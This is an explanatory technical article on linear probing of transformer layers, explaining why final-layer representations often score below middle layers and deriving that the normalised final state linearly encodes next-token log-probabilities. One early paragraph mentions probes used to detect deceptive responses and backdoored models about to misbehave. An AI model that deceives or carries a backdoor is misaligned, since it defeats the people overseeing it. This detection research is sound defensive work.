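# Why the final layer of a transformer can be a poor source for linear probes: training objectives and anisotropy

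## What is a linear probe reading when it reads the final layer?

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. It represents each piece of its input text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector through a stack of layers. The smaller version of BERT, Google's 2018 model, has 12 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. The model makes its prediction from the last layer's vectors. Along the way, the vectors also encode much else about the text, such as a word's grammatical role or a review's sentiment. Researchers use linear probes to find out what the vectors encode. They freeze the model, record its vectors at one layer, and train a linear classifier to predict a property from them.

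Some researchers use probes to learn what a model represents and where. Others only want good features for a classification task. Probes have also become a safety tool. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) lists work that uses them to detect false statements, deceptive responses and deliberately backdoored models that are about to misbehave. Such a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples.

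In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) describe the final layer as the conventional choice for training a probe, but in most of the language models they tested, a layer a little past the middle scored slightly higher. The purpose of the final layer's vector may help explain why.

### From token to prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's starting vector, called an embedding, in a table that holds one vector per vocabulary entry. Each embedding has $d$ coordinates; in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ is 4,096. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in "river bank" as in "bank loan".

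The vector then passes through $L$ blocks (the words "block" and "layer" are interchangeable here). Each block contains an attention module, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feedforward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after block $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the attention output and $m_\ell$ the feedforward output. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It is simply the sum of the original embedding and every module's output so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, and so whatever one block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. For "bank", an early attention module might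 add something derived from "river", and every later block can then use it.

A sum of more and more vectors tends to get longer, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason transformers need normalisation. In the usual modern arrangement, pre-norm, each module receives a normalised copy of the residual stream while the stream itself stays as it was. One more normalisation follows the last block. The traditional version, layer normalisation, is

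$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta,$$

where $\mu(h)$ and $\sigma(h)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own $d$ coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that are the same for every token, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Most recent models use a cheaper variant, RMSNorm, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes. RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

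Then comes the prediction. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary token, and the dot product of a row with the normalised vector is that token's score, its logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole step as

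$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(h_L)\big).$$

The model's output stage is a linear classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. A probe on the final layer is a second linear classifier that takes the same input, or that input before the final normalisation.

### Two training objectives

The training objective determines what the output stage has to predict. GPT, Llama and Qwen are trained on next-token prediction, so a model given "The boat drifted toward the river" has to assign high probability to "bank". Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the final vector at "river" is used to predict the word that follows.

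In masked language modelling, the objective behind BERT, the model receives "The boat drifted toward the river ____ at dusk", with a placeholder for the hidden token, and has to predict "bank" from the words on both sides. (BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence follows another.) Both language-modelling objectives use the cross-entropy loss $-\log p(\text{correct token})$, which is about 0.7 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

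### The probe and its training

For a property with $K$ possible values, a linear probe computes

$$\text{logits} = Wh + b,$$

where $h$ is the frozen vector, $W$ is a matrix with $K$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b$ is a vector of $K$ offsets. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and training picks the $W$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid h_i) \;+\; \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

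over $n$ labelled examples. The first term is again cross-entropy. The second, the L2 penalty, is the sum of the squared weights times a constant $\lambda$, and it keeps the weights small. It is there because of the dimensions involved: with a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones. For the same reason only accuracy on held-out examples counts for anything. In scikit-learn, a standard Python library, the user sets the penalty through a constant $C$ that works the other way round, so that a smaller $C$ means stronger shrinkage.

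With two classes, the probe reduces to a single score, $w \cdot h + b$, whose sign gives the answer. The score depends only on the component of $h$ along $w$, so, as Tsatsos points out, moving $h$ in any perpendicular direction doesn't change it. But the L2 penalty makes the result depend on each coordinate's scale, because a coordinate with small values needs a large weight to influence the score, and the penalty discourages large weights. Tsatsos therefore standardised every coordinate first, subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation.

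A transformer produces one vector per token, but many labels apply to a whole text. When a label applies to a single word, the probe can read that word's vector directly. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) did this in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, which tested BERT and other models on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. When a label applies to a whole text, the researcher has to pool the token vectors into one. Odonnat and colleagues averaged over all content tokens, leaving out the markers for start, end and padding. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. In a next-token model, the last token is also a natural choice, since only its vector can draw on the entire text.

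In BERT-type models, the "pooled" output can be mistaken for the final layer's vector for the classification token, a special token at the start of the input. According to *Model outputs*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's transformer library, the pooled output is that vector after a further linear layer and a tanh function, with the linear layer's weights learned from the sentence-order task. A probe on the pooled output therefore doesn't read the final layer directly.

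Because average pooling and the probe are both linear, the probe's logits for the pooled vector equal the average of the logits it would give each token separately. A single informative token in a long document can therefore have little effect on the pooled logits.

### Presence, linear recovery and cosine similarity

A low probe score doesn't necessarily mean that the vector lacks the information. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, where $x_1$ is 1 if the phrase contains "not" and $x_2$ is 1 if its adjective is negative. The probe must distinguish unfavourable phrases from favourable ones.

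| Phrase | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Unfavourable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0 | no |
| not good | 1 | 0 | yes |
| bad | 0 | 1 | yes |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | no |

A phrase is unfavourable exactly when its two coordinates differ. This is the exclusive-or function, which no linear probe can compute. A linear probe's score is $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. The scores of "good" and "not bad" add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the scores of "not good" and "bad". A correct probe would need the first sum to be negative and the second to be positive, which is impossible.

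The best straight line classifies three of the four phrases correctly. Cross-entropy training does not find such a line, because its loss is lowest at $w_1 = w_2 = b = 0$, where every phrase gets a probability of one half.

If we add a third coordinate to the vector, the product $x_1x_2$, the linear score $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$ classifies all four phrases correctly. The new coordinate adds no information, because it is a function of the other two, but it puts the information into a form that a linear map can use. A transformer block can create a coordinate like this and a later block can cancel it, so linear readability may rise and fall with depth while the information stays the same.

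*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-style model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of its ownership and whose turn it is. The model represented the board almost perfectly, but in terms of ownership rather than colour.

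Lee and colleagues define linear representation relative to a model, a location in it, a property and a dataset. The property is linearly represented if some $W$ and $b$ keep the average loss below a chosen tolerance. They treat whether the model uses the information as a separate question, which no probe can answer without an experiment that changes the vector and observes the output.

One way to check a failed linear probe is to try a stronger one. Liu and colleagues did this with ELMo, an older model built on recurrent networks instead of a transformer. On detecting grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.37 and a probe with one hidden layer scored 47.45, so the vectors contained much of what the linear probe had missed. On identifying the phrases that a conjunction joins, adding a hidden layer helped far less than letting the probe combine information from neighbouring words, and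 Liu and colleagues concluded that the vectors lacked what this task needed.

Cosine readout is a different procedure, and people often run it together with probing. It takes two raw vectors and computes

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nothing is trained, so nothing can learn to ignore an irrelevant coordinate. Take two reviews with vectors $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, 10)$, where the first coordinate carries the sentiment and the second is the same for every text. Their cosine is 0.98, and by that measure they are near-duplicates. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ tells them apart without error.

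Real residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values. Tsatsos encountered them when measuring the angle between the "safety directions" of a base model and a successor trained from it. Each direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used. Tsatsos declined to interpret these raw values, and the cosine settled at about 0.82 once each coordinate was divided by its standard deviation.

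### Before or after the final normalisation

"The last hidden state" can mean $h_L$, the vector straight out of the last block, or $N(h_L)$, the vector that the unembedding matrix receives. Software libraries differ in which one they return. Hugging Face warns that the last entry in its list of hidden states may not match the output it labels the last hidden state, because some models normalise the vector first. Modular's library offers normalised hidden states as a separate option. Tsatsos checked Hugging Face's code for the Qwen2 and Llama families and found that every entry in the list is the raw residual stream except the last, which is normalised. If a researcher plots probe accuracy by layer from that list, the final point therefore comes from normalised vectors and all the earlier points from raw ones.

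The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ matter little to a linear probe, which can absorb a fixed rescaling and shift into its own $W$ and $b$, though they have some effect on the L2 penalty. The division by $\sigma(h)$ matters more. It differs from token to token, so no fixed matrix can undo it, and it removes any information that only the vector's length carried.

The measured differences between probing before and after normalisation are small. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), the error of a linear fit was 0.0004 before the final normalisation and 0.0003 after it. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares probes that recover a sentence's grammatical tree from raw and from normalised vectors. Their best scores are almost equal, at 0.7755 and 0.7741. But the gap exceeds 0.015 at the deepest layers,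 where the raw vectors grow sharply in length. A gap that size is enough to obscure a comparison in which the final layer scores only about 0.01 lower.

Even with the measurement point fixed, the question remains why linear structure shows up more clearly in middle layers than in the last one. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem. One explanation, objective specialisation, is that late layers keep what the training objective needs and drop or reshape the rest, so properties with little bearing on the predicted token become harder to recover. Another, anisotropy, is that final-layer vectors point in a narrow range of directions, which makes them harder for a probe to tell apart.

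## How much worse does the final layer do?

The final layer often does worse, as both explanations assume, but the size of the gap depends on the model, the task and exactly where the researcher reads the vector. It also depends on whether the researcher chose the comparison layer in advance or picked the best-performing one after seeing the results.

### An early comparison in BERT

*BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, compares layers on named-entity recognition, the task of marking the words in a sentence that name people, places or organisations. A separately trained tagger used vectors from one or more layers of the frozen 12-layer model. The scores are F1, which balances the share of marked names that are correct against the share of real names that the tagger finds.

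| Vectors given to the tagger | F1 (development set) |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 91.0 |
| Last layer | 94.9 |
| Second-to-last layer | 95.6 |
| Weighted sum of all 12 layers | 95.5 |
| Weighted sum of the last four layers | 95.9 |
| Last four layers, concatenated | 96.1 |
| *No freezing: whole model fine-tuned* | 96.4 |

The last layer scored 0.7 points lower than the second-to-last layer. That difference is small in absolute terms, but it is nearly half the gap between the frozen last layer and a fully fine-tuned model.

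The tagger, though, was a two-layer bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions) with a classifier on top, not a linear probe. It can extract information that a linear probe would miss. It can also gather context on its own, which helps explain why even the input embeddings, which contain no context, reached 91.0. A linear probe might have shown a larger gap. Above the embeddings, the comparison tests only the last two layers individually, so we can't tell from it which layer is best.

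### Thirty-two embedding tasks

In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues compared layers across the full depth of several models. The models included BERT, two families of next-token transformers (Pythia and Llama 3), and Mamba, which processes text with a recurrence instead of attention. Another was LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 retrained to produce text embeddings. They tested each layer's vectors on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

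*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives exact averages for three models, with gains towards the low end of that range. From the last layer to the best one, the average rose from 64.7% to 66.8% for LLM2Vec, which has 8 billion parameters, from 49.8% to 53.3% for Pythia 410M, and from 46.9% to 50.9% for Mamba 130M.

Only ten of the 32 tasks use a linear probe. These are the classification tasks, for which MTEB trains a logistic regression on the frozen vectors. The other 22 cover clustering, reranking, pair classification and sentence similarity, and use distances or similarities between the raw vectors. The averages combine both kinds of task, so the 16-point figure is not an estimate of how much a linear probe would gain.

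The final layer was sometimes the best. In four of the five image models that Skean and colleagues tested, accuracy kept rising to the end. In Pythia 410M, the final layer was best on 3.4% of the tasks, close to the roughly 4% expected by chance if all 24 layers were equally good. How often the final layer comes first is therefore a poor measure of how far behind it is.

### Nine language models and 24 classification tasks

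Odonnat and colleagues used linear probes throughout, so their language-model results are the most direct measurement available. They tested three sizes each of Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks from a multilingual edition of MTEB. The tasks cover 31 languages and include Bulgarian shop reviews and Swahili news.

The probes take their input from eight points in each block, including the outputs of both normalisations, the attention module and the feedforward module. The nine models have 284 blocks in total, so the full grid has 284 × 8 × 24, or 54,528, probe evaluations.

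Each probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty ($C = 1$), trained on only 8 to 16 labelled texts per class. The benchmark repeats this ten times with new samples and averages the results. With so few examples, a score depends on how easily a probe can learn the property as well as on whether a good linear boundary exists. The gap might be different with thousands of examples.

The baseline is the final hidden state before the final normalisation. The main alternative is the residual stream at 60% relative depth, which is the 19th block in the 32-layer Llama3 8B. A second alternative, LN2, is the output of the second normalisation in the block at that depth. The table's last column gives each model's best result across all combinations of layer and reading point.

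| Model | Final layer, residual stream | 60% depth, residual stream | 60% depth, LN2 | Best of all locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 (+0.6) | 57.6 (+2.1) | 58.1 (+2.5) |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 (+0.1) | 59.4 (+2.9) | 60.1 (+3.6) |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 (+0.7) | 61.1 (+3.5) | 61.6 (+4.1) |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 (−1.1) | 58.6 (+2.0) | 58.6 (+2.0) |
| Llama3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 (+0.8) | 61.1 (+2.2) | 61.3 (+2.4) |
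| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 (+1.3) | 62.3 (+2.4) | 62.8 (+2.9) |
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 (+0.2) | 61.1 (+2.0) | 61.6 (+2.6) |
| Gemma3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 (+0.8) | 63.1 (+2.3) | 63.8 (+3.0) |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 (+1.0) | 64.2 (+2.6) | 64.3 (+2.8) |

*Average test accuracy in %, with the gain over the final layer in points. Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.1 from the difference between the printed accuracies.*

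Moving the residual-stream probe from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points, with an average gain of about 0.5. Reading LN2 at the same depth improved accuracy for every model, by 2.44 points on average.

A gain of two or three points matters on this benchmark. Odonnat and colleagues ranked Gemma3 12B and 4B against seven dedicated embedding models, entering each Gemma model twice. With final-layer vectors, the two models came ninth and last of the eleven entries. With vectors from LN2 at 60% depth, they came third and fourth, without further training.

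### What changes when the probe reads LN2

The 2.44 points are not the price of using the final layer, because LN2 differs from the residual stream in more than depth. In order, the steps inside a block are:

$$u_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell, \qquad \text{LN2}_\ell = N_\ell(u_\ell), \qquad h_\ell = u_\ell + m_\ell.$$

The residual-stream probe takes $h_\ell$ as input and the LN2 probe takes $N_\ell(u_\ell)$, so switching from the first to the second changes two things. Normalisation gives the token vectors comparable lengths before they are averaged. The vectors also come from an earlier point in the block, before the feedforward output $m_\ell$ is added to the residual stream.

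At 60% depth, this switch adds about 2.0 points, four times as much as moving from the last layer to 60% depth along the residual stream. It adds less at the final layer, where in eight of the nine models the best of the block's eight reading points gained no more over the baseline than the best layer of the residual stream did. The choice of layer and the choice of reading point evidently reinforce each other.

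Of the two changes, the normalisation probably matters more. Odonnat and colleagues also probed $u_\ell$, the vector just before LN2, and it was not the best place to probe in any of the nine models. LN2 was the best in eight of them. In the ninth, Gemma3 4B, the best was the first linear layer of the feedforward module. That layer's output is a linear function of LN2's output, so a linear probe on LN2 can draw any boundary that a linear probe on that layer can.

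Llama3 1B, the only model that lost accuracy on the residual stream at 60% depth, shows how much the reading point can matter. On siSwati news classification, its accuracy was 70.8% at the last layer, 51.6% on the residual stream at 60% depth and 74.4% on LN2 at that depth. Only a feedforward module and a normalisation separate the last two reading points. The task has only 80 documents, so these numbers are noisy. Without this task and one on Italian legal cases, the model's average accuracy would have risen by about 0.4 points instead of falling by 1.1.

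### Sentiment gains and topic loses

The average difference is half a point, but some tasks showed much larger differences in both directions. Averaged over the nine models, the residual stream at 60% depth beat the last layer on 15 tasks and lost on nine. The biggest gain was 8.9 points, on the sentiment of Polish reviews, and the biggest loss was 5.4 points, on the Italian legal cases.

Whether the middle or the last layer does better depends largely on the kind of task. Eight of the 24 tasks are sentiment classification, and the middle layer did better on all of them, by 3.8 points on average. On the other 16, most of which are topic classification, it did 1.1 points worse on average. The last layer was 4.7 points better at sorting tweets by subject. Reading LN2 at 60% depth removed most of these losses. It improved results on 21 of the 24 tasks, by an average of 5.3 points on sentiment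 and 1.0 on the rest.

A few tasks are no use for comparing layers. For example, when the task was to judge whether Swedish sentences are acceptable, all three options scored between 50% and 51%, about the same as guessing between two answers. Tasks like this pull the average gap towards zero.

The sentiment result fits the older literature. In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, results for sentiment and toxic language peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the end. In a 28-layer model, the 15th layer was best for truthfulness, hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and two other traits. Probes for the location of places and the dates of events instead levelled off about halfway through the network, so later layers brought little further benefit.

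Some of that evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to the vector and observe how the model's output changes. Steering probably favours the middle layers because no later block can act on a change made at the last layer. That reason is unrelated to how readable the layers are, so the probe results are the better guide here.

### A valley in the middle

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a differently shaped curve for some of the same model families. The study covers base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, along with two text-embedding models. On MTEB's classification tasks, performance rose through the early layers, dipped at around 40–60% depth and recovered near the top. Retrieval, pair classification and sentence similarity followed the same pattern. Clustering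 mostly improved with depth, though noisily, and reranking hardly changed. Performance usually peaked in the last few layers, but not consistently in the final one.

The same region did badly on two other tests. The first used a linear probe to recover the input token at each position. The probe succeeded easily in the earliest layers, did worst around the middle, improved again and then declined near the end. The second test compared an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared most of the original's words but not its meaning. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. This is a form of cosine readout. With averaged token vectors, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers too.

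This contradicts Skean and colleagues fairly directly. They found that in Pythia's middle layers a text's token vectors spread over fewer directions, and argued that this compression filters out noise and produces good embeddings. Rizwan and colleagues found their valley at the compressed layers and just after them. They also found a similar valley where the spread of the vectors stayed roughly constant with depth, so compression can't be the whole cause.

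The conflict with Odonnat and colleagues is fairly mild. Their clear peak between 50% and 70% depth was in LN2, while the raw residual stream at 60% barely beat the last layer. The choice of tasks may explain more of the difference, since the results for sentiment and topic were far apart. The disagreement still matters in practice because a fixed depth of 60% would put a probe at the edge of the valley that Rizwan and colleagues describe. On their evidence, a researcher who distrusts the last layer should probe a few layers earlier, not 40% of the network earlier.

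### Protein language models

A similar gap appears in protein language models, which are transformers trained on chains of amino acids instead of text, mostly with one token per amino acid. Biologists use their last-layer vectors to predict properties such as a protein's stability or its location in the cell. In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of 13 such models on 15 tasks. They skipped nine impractical model-task combinations, leaving 186.

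The deepest layer was the best one in about 21% of these cases with linear probes, and in 16% with a classifier or regression based on the ten nearest neighbours. By the standard used for Pythia, this is fairly good, since the last of 30 equally good layers would be best about 3% of the time. But cutting a model off at its best layer improved results by up to 37% over the last layer.

The kind of task mattered here too. Twelve of the 15 tasks concern a whole protein, and on most of these, performance rose steeply in the first few layers, peaked between 10% and 90% depth and then declined. The other three concern single amino acids, for example whether a given one belongs to a helix. On these, performance improved with almost every layer in most models.

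Joeres and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, which also concerns single amino acids. As evidence, they showed that a linear probe's loss on the models' own training task fell almost continuously with depth. After they fine-tuned one model, ESM-2 150M, separately on six tasks, its performance on each task generally rose with depth all the way to the last layer, while its layers became worse at predicting masked amino acids.

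The effect of training type was less clear. Three of the four next-token models dropped less at the final layer than the masked models did, but the fourth, ProGen2 Large, dropped about as much. Skean and colleagues had identified next-token training as the likely reason for strong middle layers in text models, and the protein results don't support simply extending that idea to proteins.

### Picking the layer afterwards

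Most of the larger figures above compare the last layer with the best layer, which inflates the gap because random error affects which layer scores best. Suppose a model has 32 layers that are equally good for some task, and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 32 scores will exceed the last layer's score by about two points on average, although there is no real difference. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so their errors are partly shared. Averaging over many tasks shrinks it further, but the bias always favours the best layer.

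Odonnat and colleagues treat their best-location results as upper bounds because finding the best location requires the test scores. On the residual stream alone, the best layer for each model recovered on average 39.3% of the gain from the best location, or roughly 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 points for the fixed depth of 60%. For the nine models in this benchmark, the final layer's typical disadvantage on the raw residual stream is between half a point and one point, with individual tasks several points to either side.

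Odonnat and colleagues chose even the fixed depth using results from these same nine models. They picked 60% because it was the average of the best LN2 depths, and LN2 because it performed best in eight of the models. There was little room for overfitting, since one choice had to serve all the models and tasks. LN2 at 60% still captured 86% of the best possible gain. But the best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for Llama3 and Gemma3, and the best depth for a fourth family could easily fall outside that range.

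A researcher with labelled data can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on one part of the data and measuring its accuracy on another. Choosing the layer may not require many labels. With the ESM-2 protein models, Joeres and colleagues needed only 15% of each dataset to find a layer that reached at least 95% of the best layer's performance, and all three random subsamples led to the same layer.

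## What does the training objective require of the final layer?

The usual explanation for the final layer's weaker scores is that it is specialised for the training objective. For most layers, such specialisation has to be shown empirically, but for the final hidden state much of it follows from the architecture and the loss function. In a next-token model, the normalised final hidden state encodes the model's next-token log-probabilities linearly and, under a mild condition, contains no other information.

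### What the rest of the model does with each vector

Voita, Sennrich and Titov point out in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) that a token's vector both helps predict the output at its own position and supplies information to the vectors of other tokens. Suppose a 32-layer model processes the text "The boat drifted toward the river". The vector for "boat" after block 10 is an input to block 11 at its own position and, through attention, at every later position. Information about the boat may do little to help predict the next word, "drifted", but it helps predict "river" later in the sentence. Training therefore encourages middle-layer vectors to carry information that isn't needed for the predictions at their own positions.

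Only the output stage follows the last block, so no attention module can carry the final hidden state's contents to another position. The state is therefore used for a single prediction. Transfer between positions ends slightly earlier, at the last block's attention module, because the feedforward network after it processes each position separately.

In a masked model such as BERT, the final state predicts the token at its own position instead of the next one. Training selects 15% of the tokens for prediction, replaces 80% of these with a placeholder and 10% with a random token, and leaves the rest unchanged. Nothing in the input marks an unchanged token as selected, so the final state at any ordinary token has to support predicting that token. A probe for the part of speech of "river" therefore gets a vector used to predict "river" if the model is BERT, but one used to predict the next token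 if it is GPT.

### The gradient at the final layer

The same asymmetry appears in the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the training signal. Write $s_t = N(h_{L,t})$ for the normalised final state at position $t$, $p_t$ for the predicted distribution, and $y_t$ for a vector with a 1 at the actual next token and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is $p_t - y_t$. The logits are $W_U s_t$, so the chain rule gives

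$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_t} = W_U^\top (p_t - y_t),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss summed over all positions. Only position $t$'s own prediction appears on the right. Written out, the gradient is the probability-weighted average of all the rows of $W_U$, minus the row of the correct token. A step against it moves $s_t$ towards the correct token's row and away from that average.

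For a vector in an earlier layer $\ell$, the gradient is a sum over later positions:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = \sum_{t' \ge t} J_{t',t}^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{t'}}{\partial h_{L,t'}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{t'}$ is the loss at position $t'$, and $J_{t',t}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final state at $t'$ with respect to the earlier-layer vector at $t$. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the middle-layer vector for the tenth token can receive a training signal from 991 predictions. At the final layer, every term except $t' = t$ is zero.

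If a context occurs many times with different continuations, the average of $y_t$ is the actual distribution $q$ of next tokens, and the average gradient is $W_U^\top(p - q)$, which is zero when $p = q$. A property such as sentiment affects this gradient only through $q$.

This shows that the loss is no lower when the final state keeps information unrelated to the next token. But the model may not have to discard that information, since the vector might have room for it.

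### The final state as a list of log-probabilities

Whether there is room depends on the unembedding matrix. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p = W_U\, s - c\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad c = \log \sum_v e^{w_v \cdot s},$$

where $w_v$ is the row for token $v$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The constant $c$ depends on the context but is the same for every token. It disappears if we subtract from each log-probability the average over the whole vocabulary. Call the resulting vector of centred log-probabilities $r$. Then

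$$r = \widetilde W s,$$

where $\widetilde W$ is $W_U$ with the average row subtracted from every row. Suppose $\widetilde W$ has full column rank, which means that no direction in the state space is perpendicular to all of its rows. Then we can solve for the state:

$$s = (\widetilde W^\top \widetilde W)^{-1}\, \widetilde W^\top r.$$

The state is a fixed linear function of the centred log-probabilities. Full rank requires a vocabulary of at least $d + 1$ tokens, and language models have far more. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions and about 128,000 tokens.

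A linear probe on $s$ computes $Ws + b$. Substituting the last equation turns this into a weighted sum of the centred log-probabilities plus an offset. Conversely, any weighted sum of the entries of $r = \widetilde W s$ is linear in $s$. So a linear probe on the normalised final state and a linear classifier on the model's output log-probabilities can have the same decision boundaries. In practice their scores may differ, because the L2 penalty affects the two classifiers differently.

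If two contexts have identical next-token distributions, their normalised final states are identical too, and no probe can tell them apart, linear or not.

The inversion works on real models. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that uses log-probability ratios for only $d + 1$ tokens, and applies it to compress a distribution over the whole vocabulary into about $d$ numbers.

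### Two topics with one final state

A three-token vocabulary and a two-coordinate state are enough to show the effect. Let the rows of $W_U$ be $(1, 0)$ for "rose", $(0, 1)$ for "fell" and $(0, 0)$ for "steadied". The logit of "steadied" is then always 0, so the first coordinate of the state equals $\log(p_\text{rose}/p_\text{steadied})$ and the second equals $\log(p_\text{fell}/p_\text{steadied})$.

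| Context | $p$(rose) | $p$(fell) | $p$(steadied) | Final state $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the good results, the share price | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.69, 0) |
| After the heavy rain, the river | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.69, 0) |
| After the profit warning, the share price | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0, 0.69) |
| After the long drought, the river | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0, 0.69) |

A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ separates the contexts that lead to a rise from those that lead to a fall, but no probe can separate finance from rivers, because each finance context has the same final state as a river context. The topic must have been available earlier in the network, because the model had to use it to predict how a drought affects a river or how a profit warning affects a share price, but it is no longer needed at the final state.

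Suppose training starts with $s = (0, 0)$ for the first two contexts, so that every token has a probability of one third. In each context, the average gradient is $W_U^\top(p - q) = (-0.17,\ 0.08)$. Training therefore moves the two states in the same direction to the same point.

### How much a real distribution can carry

Predicting the next token from a real vocabulary requires much more information about the context than it does in this example. Suppose the vocabulary also included the token "flooded", which might follow the river contexts once in 100 times and the share-price contexts once in 100,000. Its log-probabilities in the two kinds of context would differ by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, ten times the difference that separates a rise from a fall in the table. If the state has a third coordinate to hold this difference, a linear probe can read the topic easily.

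Because of the logarithm, even a very unlikely token can reveal a lot about the context, but training only weakly rewards predicting such tokens accurately. If the model gave "flooded" a probability of 0.005 after both topics, its average loss would rise by only about 0.003. A model with limited capacity may therefore blur distinctions that affect only rare tokens.

Next-token patterns can also reflect general categories that no individual token names. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". They made a table of which subjects can follow which attributes and decomposed it into its main directions of variation. The strongest direction separated animals from plants, and the second separated mammals from other animals. These categories emerged without labels in the data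 because "hunts in groups" and "lives in water" share more continuations with each other than either does with "grows roots". They also showed that a simplified model trained with squared error learns the stronger directions first.

What the final layer must encode also depends on where the text ends. After "Overall, the film was", the reviewer's opinion appears directly as a difference between the log-probabilities of "wonderful" and "terrible". After the full stop at the end of the same review, the most likely next tokens are words that can begin any sentence, and the opinion can shift their probabilities only slightly. Middle-layer vectors don't depend on the next word in this way, because attention may use the opinion many tokens later.

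Nazir and colleagues showed that next-token distributions reveal a good deal about the preceding text. A final state restricted to log-probabilities can therefore still contain a lot of information. The derivation shows what form this information takes, but the amount depends on the model and the text.

### Where the exact result loosens

A matrix can have full column rank and still be close to losing it. Suppose that moving the state by one unit in some direction changes the centred log-probabilities by only 0.001 in total length. A move of 10 units then changes them by 0.01, and the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities changes by less than 2%. The state could store a topic label in that direction with almost no effect on the loss, and a probe could read it easily. The label would still be a linear function of the log-probabilities, but one that multiplies tiny differences by huge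 weights, so the theorem would hold but we would learn almost nothing from it. Token vectors can be nearly dependent in practice. Nazir and colleagues' reconstruction worked better with $d + 100$ randomly chosen tokens than with the first $d$, and they suspect that some of the first $d$ had almost linearly dependent vectors.

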